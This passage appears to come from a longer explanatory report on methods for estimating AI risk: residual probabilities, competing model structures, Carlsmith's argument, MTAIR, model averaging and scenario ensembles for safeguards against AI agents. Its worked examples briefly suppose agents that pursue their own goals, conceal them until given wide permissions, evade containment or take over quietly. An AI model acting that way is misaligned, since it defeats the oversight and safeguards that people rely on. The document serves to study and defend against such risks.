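Carpenter and colleagues use a standard insurance model in which catastrophes arrive at random and each causes a random loss. In its simplest form, the expected loss is again frequency multiplied by average loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one kind of accident has happened about once every 50 years and costs $10 billion, for an expected loss of $0.2 billion a year. Another kind hasn't happened yet, but on average it would happen about once every 200 years and cost $100 billion, which adds $0.5 billion a year. An analyst who relied only on past accidents would miss more than two-thirds of the expected loss.

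Carpenter and colleagues take their example of such a story from the US government's terrorism insurance programme. In 2024 the programme asked insurers to imagine a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday, with 100 pounds of TNT, a stated quantity of radioactive caesium and a light wind from the southwest. The insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, business interruption and injuries to workers. In the request that Carpenter and colleagues quote, the programme doesn't ask how likely such an attack is, so the request is a precedent for only part of what they want underwriters to do.

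The probabilities are harder to estimate, because Carpenter and colleagues want "thick" stories that detail causes and possible remedies, and detail can make a story seem likelier. They recommend keeping the underwriters independent of the storytellers. That should help, but the detail in the story about Poland swayed the forecasters in Istanbul even though they hadn't written it. The underwriters could also estimate the probability of the broad class, such as any radioactive attack on an American city, before they read the story, and then use the story only to estimate the loss.

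Public discussion of such stories can also make people more afraid than the evidence warrants. Slovic and colleagues give the example of genetic engineering, where scientists themselves raised some hypothetical dangers and people in the debate that followed forgot they were hypothetical. Carpenter and colleagues hope that their process will sometimes have the opposite effect, since examining an implausible story in a structured way should limit the weight people give it.

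### Why no evidence fixes the residual

Even a good search will miss something, so a residual branch adds an explicit entry for "anything else". In the running example, it belongs inside each row of the table, because the rows already cover every future and only the list of routes to harm is incomplete. The 1% for futures without wide permissions might consist of 0.7% for routes to harm that the analyst can describe and 0.3% for all others.

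The idea is old in risk analysis. *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* (Derbyshire, 2026) describes a 1981 paper in which Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick imagined a critic who worried only about the scenarios the analyst hadn't thought of. They answered with a catch-all category for those scenarios, but acknowledged that someone would still have to give it a probability.

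For some hazards, past records can be used to estimate the residual, which is the probability of the outcomes that the chain leaves out. Slovic and colleagues report that about 1 in 300 dams fails when the reservoir first fills. That rate includes failures from causes that no engineer had listed. If a fault tree accounted for failures in only 1 dam in 1,000, the difference of about 0.23% would be an estimate of the residual.

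AI agents have no such record. If they had operated for three years without causing severe harm by an unlisted route, and the chance was the same each year, even an annual probability of 63% would leave a 5% chance of seeing no such harm, so the record would rule out very little. After 1,000 years without such harm, the same calculation would give an annual probability of 0.3%. Reactors can accumulate 1,000 years of operation quickly because there are hundreds of them, but severe harm from AI agents is counted for the whole world, so that record grows by only one year each year. The chance is also unlikely to stay the same as the agents become more capable.

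The pruned trees don't supply a correction either, such as doubling or tripling the residual. The students with pruned trees gave "other" about a third of the share it needed, and the mechanics gave it about half. The psychologists could measure those shortfalls because they had removed the branches themselves and knew what was missing, which nobody knows for AI.

The economist G. L. S. Shackle had a deeper objection, which Derbyshire applies to risk analysis. Some possibilities already exist but are hidden from the analyst, while others don't exist until somebody makes a decision that creates them, and the risk analysis itself may prompt that decision. Derbyshire's example is a central bank that regulates one financial risk and sees it return elsewhere in a different form. In the running example, operators who read the estimate might replace one agent with wide permissions with fifty with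 narrow ones, and the fifty might together be able to do things that nobody had authorised. A search made before the estimate couldn't have found that route because it didn't exist yet.

Shackle also thought that probability was the wrong measure for a residual, because probabilities must add up to 100%. Suppose an analyst assigns 97% to the described outcomes and 3% to the residual, then discovers a new outcome that seems 5% likely. The residual is too small to cover it, so the analyst has to take at least two percentage points from the described outcomes without having learned anything about them. Derbyshire warns that people tend to make the residual too small, and that serious scenarios may then get low probabilities and too little attention.

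Shackle instead proposed rating each outcome by how surprising it would be. Several rival outcomes can all be completely unsurprising, and so can the residual, so adding a new outcome doesn't require changing the ratings of the others. But an analyst can't use these ratings to calculate an expected loss, or compare them with a limit of 1%.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, also avoids a single probability. It uses two numbers, belief and plausibility. Belief measures how much of the evidence supports a claim, and plausibility measures how much either supports it or points neither way. If 4% of the weight of evidence points to severe harm, 80% points against it and 16% points neither way, the belief in severe harm is 4% and its plausibility is 20%. An analyst can use the gap between the two numbers to represent ignorance about unknown outcomes,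 although someone still has to decide how large the gap should be.

Grossi argues that two kinds of uncertainty affect any estimate of the probability that AI will destroy humanity. State-space uncertainty is doubt about whether the list of possibilities is complete, and it is the reason for having a residual. Option uncertainty is doubt about what would follow from an action, such as trying to bring about one of the survival stories. An example from Slovic and colleagues illustrates this second kind. Levees make floods rarer, but people feel safe and build on the flood plain, so the average yearly damage can end up larger. The earlier calculation, in which halving A cut the risk to 2.5%, assumed that nothing like this would happen and that the risk in futures without wide permissions would stay at 1%.

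Wisakanto and colleagues advise leaving an ample buffer for risks that nobody can foresee. No evidence can determine the buffer's size, so choosing it is a matter of caution, but an analyst can work out how large the unforeseen risk would have to be to change a decision. If the described routes add up to 4% and the highest tolerable risk is 5%, an unforeseen risk of one percentage point is enough. The people who want to go ahead should then explain why they think the unforeseen risk is smaller than that. If the highest tolerable risk is 3%, the described routes already exceed it, so the size of the unforeseen risk doesn't matter.

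## Comparing models with different structures

A residual branch allows for routes to harm that the model does not describe. Sometimes another analyst has described those routes in a model with different stages and links. Anyone using both models then has to decide how much to believe each one.

### A chain and its rival

Suppose that one analyst thinks the running chain is the only realistic way for AI agents to do severe harm, so she puts the risk at 2%. Her colleague thinks the chain is one of four independent routes, and he gives each of the other three a probability of 6.5%. Harm happens unless all four routes fail, so his estimate is

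1 − 0.98 × 0.935³ = 19.9%, or about 20%.

(Both models are invented.) Widening her ranges would not make her model represent his view, because the ranges cover only her uncertainty about three numbers, and he disagrees that there is only one route to the harm. With the ranges used earlier, her product could never exceed 8.8%. She could stretch the range for C until some draws reached 20%, but in every draw the harm would still require A, B and C, so refusing to grant wide permissions would prevent it completely. In his model, the same refusal lowers the risk only from 19.9% to 18.3%.

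She can instead weight the two models and average them, as the analyst with two rival theories did. With 80% on the chain and 20% on its rival, the risk is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%.

With equal weights, the estimate is 11%. Most of the judgement now lies in choosing the weights. If months of research showed that C was only half as likely as she had thought, the estimate would fall from 5.6% to about 4.6%, whereas an afternoon's conversation with a colleague who persuaded her to use equal weights would nearly double it.

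The average also describes neither model, as with the seed AI whose safety measures might need an AND gate or an OR gate. She should therefore report the 2% and the 20% next to it. She can also work out which weight would change the decision. If the highest tolerable risk is 4%, the average exceeds it once the 20% model gets more than about 11% of the weight. People who can't agree on an exact weight may well agree on whether it is above or below 11%. But because the two weights add up to 100%, the average gives no weight to models that nobody has built yet.

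### Adding time to Carlsmith's argument

Froolow, whose simulation of Carlsmith's argument gave the 1.6%, wrote a second essay in 2023 about model structure. A search of AI risk forums had found many ways of estimating parameters, including surveys and prediction markets, but only one published structure, Carlsmith's. That structure doesn't model when events happen, so it can't represent whether a solution arrives just before or just after the disaster.

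Froolow therefore turned the chain into a model of which of three events happens first. One is a catastrophe caused by AI outside human control, which requires passing through Carlsmith's stages. Another is a complete solution to alignment. The third is some other disaster, such as a pandemic or a totalitarian world government. Whichever happens first prevents the others. Froolow ran the simulation thousands of times, drawing dates from the answers to his survey. He fixed the probability of each stage at its average so that any change in the results had to come from the timing.

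The risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. The respondents' median date was between 2054 and 2057 for a catastrophe and 2060 for solving alignment. An analyst who used only the medians would always find that alignment is solved slightly too late. But about a fifth of respondents expected alignment to be solved first, and drawing dates at random takes their answers into account.

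The estimate could only fall, because adding competing outcomes to the race can only make the original one less likely to happen first. Some of the lost probability also went to other disasters, so the total risk of disaster fell by less than 3.1 points. Froolow may also have counted some reductions in risk twice. The race treats Carlsmith's alignment stage as being about whether safety is easy, and handles hard but solvable alignment separately. If respondents had already allowed for a late solution in their stage estimates, the race would reduce their risk for it again.

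Even so, altering an assumption that hardly anyone had discussed changed the estimate by up to a third, with every stage probability held the same. Froolow concludes that people should review structures at least as carefully as parameters. The result doesn't show that structure usually matters more than parameters, since Soares and Carlsmith differ by a factor of 15 on the same three premises.

The race model can be used to estimate the effect of delay, which a chain without dates can't do. Moving the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk in the simulation. However, the model treats alignment as a single event that removes all the risk, and it assumes that researchers lack time rather than money or skill. Froolow doesn't call it a better model in general.

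### A map of the whole debate

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project tried to put many rival assumptions into one model. It started from a 2019 diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main disagreements about AI risk. The team presented a preliminary version in a series of online posts, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Davidmanheim, 2021), and a fuller account in a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022).

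Each disputed claim is a node in the diagram, and an arrow means one claim is evidence about another. For example, people disagree about whether advanced AI will act as an agent with goals. The answer bears on whether it would try to improve itself or design its successors, which bears on how suddenly its abilities might grow, and therefore on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who rejects one claim can follow the arrows to find which conclusions should change.

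The team planned to collect probabilities from experts afterwards, but worried that experts would use the same words to mean different things. It designed an exercise in which experts sort cards labelled with terms from the debate into piles and explain their choices. At the time of the 2021 posts, the team had tried the exercise only on its own members.

In 2023 Martin, Chrisman and Englander built a working model for part of the project in Analytica, a program that draws a model as a diagram of linked variables. The model is built on Carlsmith's six premises. A menu lets the user switch between Carlsmith's estimates, those of each reviewer of his report, the reviewers' median and the user's own. A second menu adds uncertainty around the chosen estimates, based on how much the reviewers disagreed. With the reviewers' median and that spread, about one expert in ten would put the risk of existential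 catastrophe above 17%.

These switches replace the numbers but leave the six premises in place. The builders wanted to add a second model, in which survival depends on several things going right, and had not yet done so. They allowed for doubt about the argument as a whole in a different way, by asking how well arguments of this general kind have done before. The user considers five comparisons:

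- More intelligent species have displaced others.
- Past predictions of human extinction have a poor record.
- Any claim that this century is the most important in history starts out improbable.
- Long-range forecasters have often been wrong.
- People tend to overestimate how much a new technology will change society.

The user rates how strongly such comparisons point to a catastrophe, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then decides how much weight to give them relative to the detailed chain. Suppose the chain gives 5% and the comparisons give 1%. An ordinary weighted average is 4% if the chain gets three times as much weight, and 3% if the weights are equal. Researchers who discussed the model at a workshop thought its default setting gave the comparisons too little weight and suggested equal weights.

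This is a reasonable way to express distrust of a long argument, but choosing the ratings takes as much judgement as assessing the premises. For example, the record of human extinction predictions can't include one that came true, because no one would be left to consult it.

### Chains that lean towards survival or doom

The same researchers thought Carlsmith's structure leaned towards optimism, because the failure of any one premise is enough to save humanity. They thought a chain in which everything must go right for humanity to survive would lean towards pessimism, so instead of switching to that structure, they wanted an estimate that balanced the two.

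Some of their objections were to particular stages. It is odd to require a trillion dollars of damage from an AI that takes over quietly, through manipulation and economic pressure. Premise 3, on the difficulty of alignment, can also be true even if some careful developers have aligned systems that help with defence, so anyone estimating premise 4 must average over worlds with and without such defenders. They suggested splitting premise 3 into whether anyone builds misaligned systems and how hard it is to build aligned ones.

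The direction of a chain also matters when reporting a median. Suppose that harm requires two stages, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, independently of the other. The risk then has a mean of 49% and a median of 45%. If survival instead requires two things to go right, with the same possible probabilities, the risk has a mean of 51% and a median of 55%. Uncertainty puts the median below the mean in the first case and above it in the second, so an analyst could make the world look safer or more dangerous by choosing which outcome to write as the chain. Reporting the mean avoids this effect.

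The project seems to have stopped. Froolow believed in 2023 that it had ended after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the Future Fund. The Analytica model came out under the project's name that year, but no later version seems to have appeared, and Martin now describes himself as formerly of the project.

Meyer's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), uses language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks. Its chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* estimates that each model built by hand took 200 to 400 hours of expert time and could represent only one worldview. Meyer reports extracting Carlsmith's argument in minutes, though with imperfect results and only preliminary validation. If building models becomes this fast, analysts can compare dozens of structures, but if the same language model builds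 them all, it may make the same mistake in each.

### How weather models earn their weights

A set of models with different structures, run on the same question, is a model ensemble. Bayesian model averaging is a standard way to combine one. The probability of an event H, given the data D, is

P(H|D) = P(M₁|D) × P(H|M₁,D) + … + P(Mₙ|D) × P(H|Mₙ,D),

where M₁ to Mₙ are the models. The calculation is the same as the one that gave 5.6%, except that the weights come from Bayes' rule. The analyst multiplies each model's starting weight by the probability it gave to what then happened, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

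In an invented example, the daily chance of rain in a dry season is 2% under one model and 20% under another. One group of forecasters starts with weights of 80% on the first model and 20% on the second, while another group weights them equally. If it rains on one of the next 30 days, the first group's weight on the second model falls from 20% to 0.7%, and the other group's falls from 50% to about 2.7%. The two groups would therefore almost agree within a month.

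Bayesian model averaging works in weather forecasting because forecasts are scored daily. Jackson and colleagues cite research in which the method produced well-calibrated forecasts, so events given a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time. Its ranges were also narrower than those from the unweighted set of models. They add that climate scientists and epidemiologists use the method too.

An analyst estimating the risk of severe harm from AI agents observes only one result, which is whether the harm has happened by the deadline. In the running example, if the deadline passes without harm, the weight on the rival model falls from 20% to 17%. If the harm happens, the weight rises to 71%, but too late for the estimate to serve its purpose. Until then, Bayes' rule returns the weights the analyst put in, and calling the calculation Bayesian model averaging doesn't make them any better supported.

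Weather forecasters also agree about much of the physics. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes a ladder of predictability, with well-understood physical processes at the top and emerging technologies at the bottom, where experts disagree about the causal mechanisms as well as the probabilities. AI risk modellers therefore most need several models, but they also have the least evidence for deciding how to weight them.

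### When models agree on the ranking

Participants in the 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling largely agreed that the field will need many models. Jackson and colleagues give two reasons. First, different questions, such as whether a system has crossed a limit and which safeguard works best, call for different models. Second, a set of models shows how much the results depend on model structure. If models built on different assumptions give similar answers, analysts should be more confident in those answers. If the answers differ, analysts can find the assumption responsible.

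They also argue that agreement on a ranking may matter more for decisions than an accurate total. We can test this with the two models from the running example. The table gives the risk of severe harm under each of three invented safeguards.

| Safeguard | Chain only | Four routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 19.9% |
| Monitoring that stops three-quarters of the harm on every route | 0.5% | 5.3% |
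| Narrower permissions, which halve the probability of A | 1% | 19.1% |
| Checks on who may give agents orders, which halve one of the other routes | 2% | 17.1% |

The totals differ by a factor of ten, but monitoring comes first in both columns. If the three options cost about the same, someone who can afford only one can choose monitoring without deciding which model is right. The order of the other two depends on the model, so choosing between them still requires weighting the models or finding a better argument about the routes.

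A ranking also doesn't show whether the best safeguard is worth its price. If the harm would cost $100 billion, as before, monitoring saves $1.5 billion on average in the chain model and about $14.6 billion in its rival. At a price of $5 billion, monitoring is therefore worth buying in the rival model but not in the chain model. Comparing a total with a legal limit raises the same difficulty. Jackson and colleagues list how to combine models and report differences in their results among the problems still to solve.

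Models may also agree because their developers share assumptions. If a shared assumption is mistaken, the models can all be wrong together, much as similar protections can fail together. The field is small enough for this to be a real worry. Developers of the SaferAI method, of the Bayesian network for cyber thresholds and of the framework that adapts nuclear risk assessment to AI all helped write the workshop paper.

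The workshop's idea that modellers might share standard components, such as a common list of the steps in a cyberattack, could make this worse. Sharing would save work and make results easier to compare, but anything missing from the list would be missing from every model that used it. Some participants wanted an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which compares climate models that separate groups develop. They noted that the panel's need for consensus has exposed it to political pressure, and that its reports have tended to understate how fast the climate would change. AI companies would have strong commercial reasons to press such a body for low estimates of risk.

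A sponsor who wants agreement between models to count as evidence could ask one team to start by assuming that disaster is the default and another to start by assuming that it isn't, and keep the teams apart until both have finished. An analyst can also avoid weighting the models and look for policies that do tolerably well in every future considered.

### Testing a model before the outcome

AI risk modellers can't check their models against records of catastrophes, as engineers can check a flood model against records of floods, and waiting for the data would defeat the purpose of the models. Near misses would help, but Jackson and colleagues report that few people document them well. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, sources disagree widely about the damage. As criminals come to use AI routinely, it will also get harder to know what they would have achieved without it.

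The workshop's participants proposed some partial tests. One is a sensitivity analysis like the one for the running chain. Another is to collect the estimates again from different people and check whether the same inputs still matter most. A model that fails this second test probably shouldn't guide research spending, but passing it is weak evidence for the model, because the running chain might give C as the most important stage whoever supplied the numbers and still omit three routes to harm.

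Experiments can test single parts of a risk model. Developers and outside evaluators already run randomised trials in which some novice hackers get access to an AI model. Modellers can compare the difference in success between those with and without access to the risk model's estimate for that step. Drills with misbehaving agents could test stage C in the same way. A good estimate of C would improve both models in the running example, since both contain the chain, but it would hardly help anyone choose between them.

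To choose between the models, the analysts need a question that they answer differently and that will be settled soon. Suppose they ask whether, within a year, criminals will use obedient AI agents to cause at least $100 million of damage. The analyst with the single chain says 10%, and her colleague with four routes says 60%. (These numbers are also invented.) If it happens, the weight on the four-route model rises from 20% to 60%, and the average risk of severe harm rises from 5.6% to 12.8%. If it doesn't, the weight falls to 10% and the average to 3.8%, just under the 4% limit.

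They would have to write down both predictions in advance, because either model could be adjusted afterwards to fit what happened. A model that predicts $100 million incidents well might still be wrong about $100 billion ones, because defenders would prepare differently for those and attackers might need abilities that no current system has. The new weights are better than the old ones only to the extent that small and large incidents have the same causes.

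## Using many scenarios without agreed probabilities

The two analysts with rival models would have to wait a year for evidence about their weights. A decision-maker who must choose a safeguard before then can leave the weights out and ask under what conditions each safeguard would fail. To find out, the decision-maker builds a scenario ensemble, a large set of futures made by systematically varying the assumptions, without having to say how likely each future is.

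This is an unusual way to use a model. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026), a paper on simulation in policy work, cites a distinction made in 1993 by Steven Bankes, who later helped develop robust decision making. In consolidative modelling, the analyst puts everything known into one model that can stand in for the real system. In exploratory modelling, which is for problems where many models are plausible, the analyst runs them all to see how the conclusions change. Each run shows only what would follow if its assumptions were true, and is not a prediction.

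### Two policies and four futures

Suppose a government is choosing between two policies for AI agents, P and Q, and its advisers have described four futures. The table gives the losses in billions of dollars (all invented).

| | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss under P | 1 | 2 | 3 | 20 |
| Loss under Q | 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Regret of P | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Regret of Q | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

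A policy's regret in a given future is its loss minus the smallest loss any available policy would have had in that future. The greatest regret is 13 for P and 3 for Q, so a government that wants to minimise its greatest regret chooses Q. The max-min rule, which compares worst outcomes directly, also favours Q, because its worst loss is 7 and P's is 20.

Neither rule needs probabilities, but under both, a single future can determine the choice, however far-fetched it is. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which covers combined climate-economy models, describes max-min decisions as often too conservative.

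The government can also work out how likely the fourth future would have to be to change the choice. If its probability is q and the other three are equally likely, the expected losses are

P: 2 × (1 − q) + 20 × q

Q: 4.33 × (1 − q) + 7 × q

and they are equal when q is about 15%. P has the lower expected loss only while the fourth future is less likely than that. The assumption about the other three hardly matters, since no way of dividing the remaining probability among them moves the threshold below 13% or above 19%.

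As with the weights on the rival models, people only need to agree on which side of the threshold the probability falls. Two ministers who put the probability of the fourth future at 1% and 10% can both choose P, and two who put it at 25% and 60% can both choose Q.

### Building 576 futures

Four futures are easy to write down and easy to choose badly. In morphological analysis, the analyst builds them from parts, by listing the uncertain factors, giving each a few levels and forming every combination. For the running example, six factors might do:

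- the probability of A: 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7
- the probability of B given A: 0.1, 0.4 or 0.7
- the probability of C given A and B: 0.02, 0.10 or 0.18
- the number of leading developers: one, a few or many
- the pressure on developers to release early: low, moderate or high
- government rules on agents in critical systems: loose, moderate or strict

Six factors at three levels each give 3⁶ = 729 combinations, called futures. The levels for A, B and C are the low, average and high values used earlier. Each future includes probabilities for the stages but isn't assigned a probability of its own.

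Some of the 729 futures make no sense. To avoid the tedium of reading them all, the analyst checks pairs of levels. Six factors make 15 pairs, and each pair of factors has nine pairs of levels, so there are 135 judgements to make. Suppose two of these pairs of levels are contradictory. A single leading developer has no rivals to beat, so it can't be under high pressure to release early, and strict rules can't go with a 0.7 probability that operators grant wide permissions. Each contradiction rules out 81 futures, and nine futures contain both, so the analyst removes 81 + 81 − 9 = 153 futures and keeps 576.

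Analysts should remove only futures that are truly contradictory. Removing a future because it seems unlikely gives it a probability of zero, and the method is meant to avoid assigning probabilities. The first contradiction is doubtful, since a lone developer might be under pressure from investors. In a real analysis it would be safer to keep those 81 futures.

A computer can run 576 futures quickly, but twenty factors at three levels each would make about 3.5 billion. When there are too many futures to run, analysts run a sample. One common method, Latin hypercube sampling, divides each factor's range into as many equal slices as there are runs and uses every slice once. A few hundred runs can then cover the whole range of every factor, though not every combination.

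### Factors that push on one another

Checking pairs shows whether two levels can occur together. It doesn't show whether they would stay together. For that there is cross-impact balance, a method that Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006. Experts score how strongly each level of one factor pushes towards or away from each level of another, from −3 to +3. The analyst then takes a complete scenario and adds up the scores:

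score of a level = sum of the pushes on it from all the other factors, at their levels in the scenario.

A scenario is consistent if, for every factor, no other level scores higher than the one in the scenario. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, use this rule for energy policy, but a small example about AI agents is easier to follow. The scores in it are invented, and each push toward one level counts equally against the opposite level.

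| Level | Pushes towards | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wide permissions | Many accidents | +2 |
| Narrow permissions | Few accidents | +2 |
| Many accidents | Strict rules | +2 |
| Few accidents | Loose rules | +1 |
| Strict rules | Narrow permissions | +2 |
| Loose rules | Wide permissions | +1 |
| Fierce competition | Wide permissions | +3 |

If competition is weak and has no effect, the scenario with wide permissions, many accidents and strict rules is inconsistent, because the strict rules give narrow permissions +2 and wide permissions −2. None of the eight combinations of permissions, accidents and rules is consistent in this case, because wide permissions bring accidents, accidents bring strict rules, strict rules narrow the permissions, accidents decrease, the rules relax, and permissions widen again.

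If competition is fierce, wide permissions score 3 − 2 = +1 and narrow permissions score −1. The only combination that then persists is wide permissions, many accidents and strict rules.

The method can handle the loops that a one-way chain leaves out. But an analyst who keeps only the consistent scenarios may discard the ones that matter most. The cycle is most dangerous when permissions are wide, accidents are frequent and the rules are still loose. Because that combination is inconsistent, the analyst would drop it and never test a policy in it. Ross and Ross acknowledge a similar limit, since their method finds the states in which a system settles and can't represent a sudden break from one regime to another. They also warn that a consistent scenario may still make little sense as a story.

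*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) suggests that AI developers use a related technique, cross-impact analysis, in which experts estimate how events change one another's likelihood. The paper describes the technique as very complex and recommends it for particularly important decisions.

### Running each policy in each future

Next the analyst runs each policy in each of the 576 futures. Suppose that a policy fails if it leaves the chain's probability above the highest tolerable risk. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the last three factors affect the risk only through the combinations they rule out. The four policies, also invented, are:

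- the current plan, which changes nothing
- a cap on permissions, which keeps the probability of A at 0.5 or below
- containment drills, which halve the probability of C
- the same drills, with the cap added only if tests show that agents often pursue their own goals (B at 0.7)

| Policy | Futures above a 4% limit | Futures above a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Current plan | 72 | 272 |
| Cap | 40 | 256 |
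| Drills | 16 | 208 |
| Drills, with the cap if needed | 0 | 208 |

People who disagree about how much risk is tolerable can still agree that drills beat the cap, because drills do better at both limits. Those who want the 1% limit will have to look for other policies, since the risk under each of the four often exceeds it.

The last policy is adaptive, meaning it includes a plan for changing course. It never exceeds the 4% limit, and the cap restricts operators in only 48 futures, compared with 144 if the government imposed it from the start. These results depend on the tests, however. If agents conceal their goals until they have wide permissions, or a developer keeps the results secret, the cap comes too late and the policy fails in the same 16 futures as the drills alone.

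All 576 futures also share the same chain structure. In the rival model with four routes to severe harm, the three routes outside the chain alone give a risk of 18.3%. Every policy in the table would fail in every future in that model, so the analyst should run the policies in both models.

### Describing the failures

A list of 72 failing futures isn't much use to a minister. In scenario discovery, the analyst looks for a short description that fits most of the failures and little else. Two measures show how good a description is:

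coverage = failing futures that fit the description / all failing futures

density = failing futures that fit the description / all futures that fit the description

The table shows three descriptions of the futures in which the current plan exceeds the 4% limit.

| Description | Futures that fit | Failures among them | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at least 0.5, B at least 0.4, C at least 0.10 | 160 | 72 | 100% | 45% |
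| A at least 0.5, B at least 0.4, C at 0.18 | 80 | 56 | 78% | 70% |
| A at 0.7, B at least 0.4, C at 0.18 | 32 | 32 | 44% | 100% |

The first description includes every failure, but most of the alarms based on it would be false. The last produces no false alarms but misses more than half the failures. The first is better for an early warning that causes little disruption, and the last is better for a proposal to shut agents down whenever the conditions hold.

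With only a few factors, an analyst can find such descriptions by eye. For larger ensembles, a common algorithm starts with all the futures and repeatedly trims a thin slice from one end of a factor's range, each time removing the slice that raises density most. The analyst then picks the step whose balance of coverage and density suits the decision. Short descriptions are also better because people have to remember them.

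### A water plan and an insurance law

Robust decision making combines these steps into a process that involves the decision-makers. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a four-part cycle. The participants agree on their goals, options and uncertainties. Analysts run the options through many futures, then look for the conditions under which they fail. Finally, the participants weigh the trade-offs and usually go back to improve the options. The analysis works backwards from a plan to the futures in which it would fail.

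One of their cases is a water agency in Southern California whose 2005 plan ignored climate change. Researchers at RAND tested the plan in 200 futures that varied six factors. They counted the plan as failing in a future if it cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate, which happened in about 120 of them. The high costs came from three conditions occurring together: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it seeping into the aquifers, and climate change affecting imported water more than expected. If any one of the three was absent, the plan did reasonably well.

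The agency could then ask what it had to do at once and what could wait. If it kept the same first steps but checked every five years whether demand was outrunning supply, and acted if it was, the plan failed in about 30 scenarios instead of about 120. The agency chose an adaptive plan that included some more early work on recycling and storing water, and this plan failed in 25 scenarios.

The other case is a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, which Congress considered renewing in 2007 and did renew. RAND modeled whether the guarantee would cost taxpayers money or save it, and only two of the model's 17 uncertain parameters mattered much: the likelihood of an attack with losses above $40 billion, and how much a future Congress would pay to property owners who had no insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would pay these owners nothing,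 and concluded that the guarantee would be expensive. According to Lempert and colleagues, almost any other assumption would have reversed that conclusion.

These accounts come from people who developed the method, and they chose cases that went well. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022), a philosophical assessment of robust decision making, points out that nobody has yet seen the long-run results of decisions made this way. The evidence that forecasts fail under deep uncertainty doesn't show that this alternative does better. The method would also be harder to apply to AI than to water, because RAND built its model of the agency on an existing platform for water planning, and AI policy has nothing comparable.

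### Why a share of futures is not a probability

In the running example, the current plan exceeds the 4% limit in 72 of 576 futures, or 12.5%. This share depends on how the analyst drew up the list of futures, so it is not the probability that the plan is inadequate. If a colleague adds a fourth, more hopeful level for C, 0.01, there are 768 futures and still 72 failures. The share falls to 9.4%, although nobody has learned anything about defenders. If the analyst had kept the contradictory futures in the original list, the share would have been 108 of 729, or 14.8%.

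Large ensembles from energy research can make this mistake easier, because their results look like statistics. Ross and Ross simulated 10,000 paths for Germany's energy system to 2050, using 15 factors with three levels each. For each date, they plot the share of paths in which emissions are on course for net zero, with a confidence interval. With 10,000 runs, a share of 50% has a 95% interval of about one percentage point either way, but that interval covers only random sampling error, not errors in the experts' scores.

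Climate researchers have found a better way to include probabilities, which is to compare policies across a range of them. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a study from 2000 in which David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and both together. There were too many possible futures to simulate, so a search algorithm picked 1,611 to represent them, and Robalino and Lempert measured each policy's regret in these futures. They also varied the probability of high climate damage and the probability that the economy would depart from textbook assumptions about learning and returns to scale, and mapped which policy was best for each combination. The tax with subsidies did better than the tax alone when both probabilities were moderate or large.

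The map serves the same purpose as the 15% threshold, but for two uncertain probabilities instead of one. Readers can find their own beliefs on it and see which policy follows from them, without accepting anyone else's.

### AI futures so far

Work on AI has mostly stopped at describing futures. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, carried out a morphological analysis at the US National Intelligence University. They used 14 factors, including how suddenly AI improves, who develops it and how fiercely countries compete, each with three or four levels. These make 15,116,544 combinations. In a survey, 79 people rated how likely each level was, and 42 rated its impact. The researchers then averaged the ratings for pairs of levels, grouped similar pairs with a clustering algorithm, and wrote up four futures:

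- **Balancing Act.** Countries turn inward, AI stays fairly weak, and advanced systems are more than 40 years away.
- **Accelerating Change.** Technology companies take over much of the power of states, and AI changes faster than institutions can manage.
- **Shadow Intelligent Networks.** Many modest systems, connected to one another, turn out to have general abilities that none has alone.
- **Emergence.** A centralised project outside the West makes a sudden leap during an arms race.

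The ratings date from 2022, before most of the AI systems now in use existed. The method also has problems that new ratings wouldn't fix. Respondents rated low capability 27% likely and development in the United States or Europe 78% likely. The average is 52.5%, but the probability of both occurring together can't exceed 27%. The three options for when advanced AI arrives got 42%, 66% and 43%, which add up to 151%. The ratings are therefore closer to rankings than to probabilities. An average also doesn't show whether two levels are compatible. In addition, the paper reports 1,120 pairs, but its 47 levels can form only 1,081 different ones.

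Kilian and colleagues say they wanted to map the range of plausible futures rather than predict one, and their list of factors is a useful start. But they didn't test any policies against those futures, so the study can't show which policies would fail or when.

*Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) credits scenario analysis with narratives that policymakers easily understand, but criticises it for exploring very little of the uncertainty and missing compounding effects. The same is true of small sets of AI scenarios, such as four AI futures or the two endings of *AI 2027*.

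Language models could make larger sets of scenarios much faster to produce. In the German energy study, one model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, simulated a panel of five experts who chose the factors, argued about them and agreed on every score. It then simulated ten stakeholders, such as an industry representative and an environmentalist, who chose one path from four. The transcripts run to more than 250,000 words, so anyone can check how the panel reached a score. Ross and Ross say the process takes days instead of months.

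They call it a proof of concept and report no comparison with a human panel. The instructions also told the stakeholders to prefer paths that reached net zero by 2050, so their choice of such a path is no evidence that it is likely or popular. As with the personas in the cyber study, agreement among characters played by one model is much weaker evidence than agreement among people. A panel like this could draft the 135 judgements for the running example, or a first set of scores, for human experts to correct.

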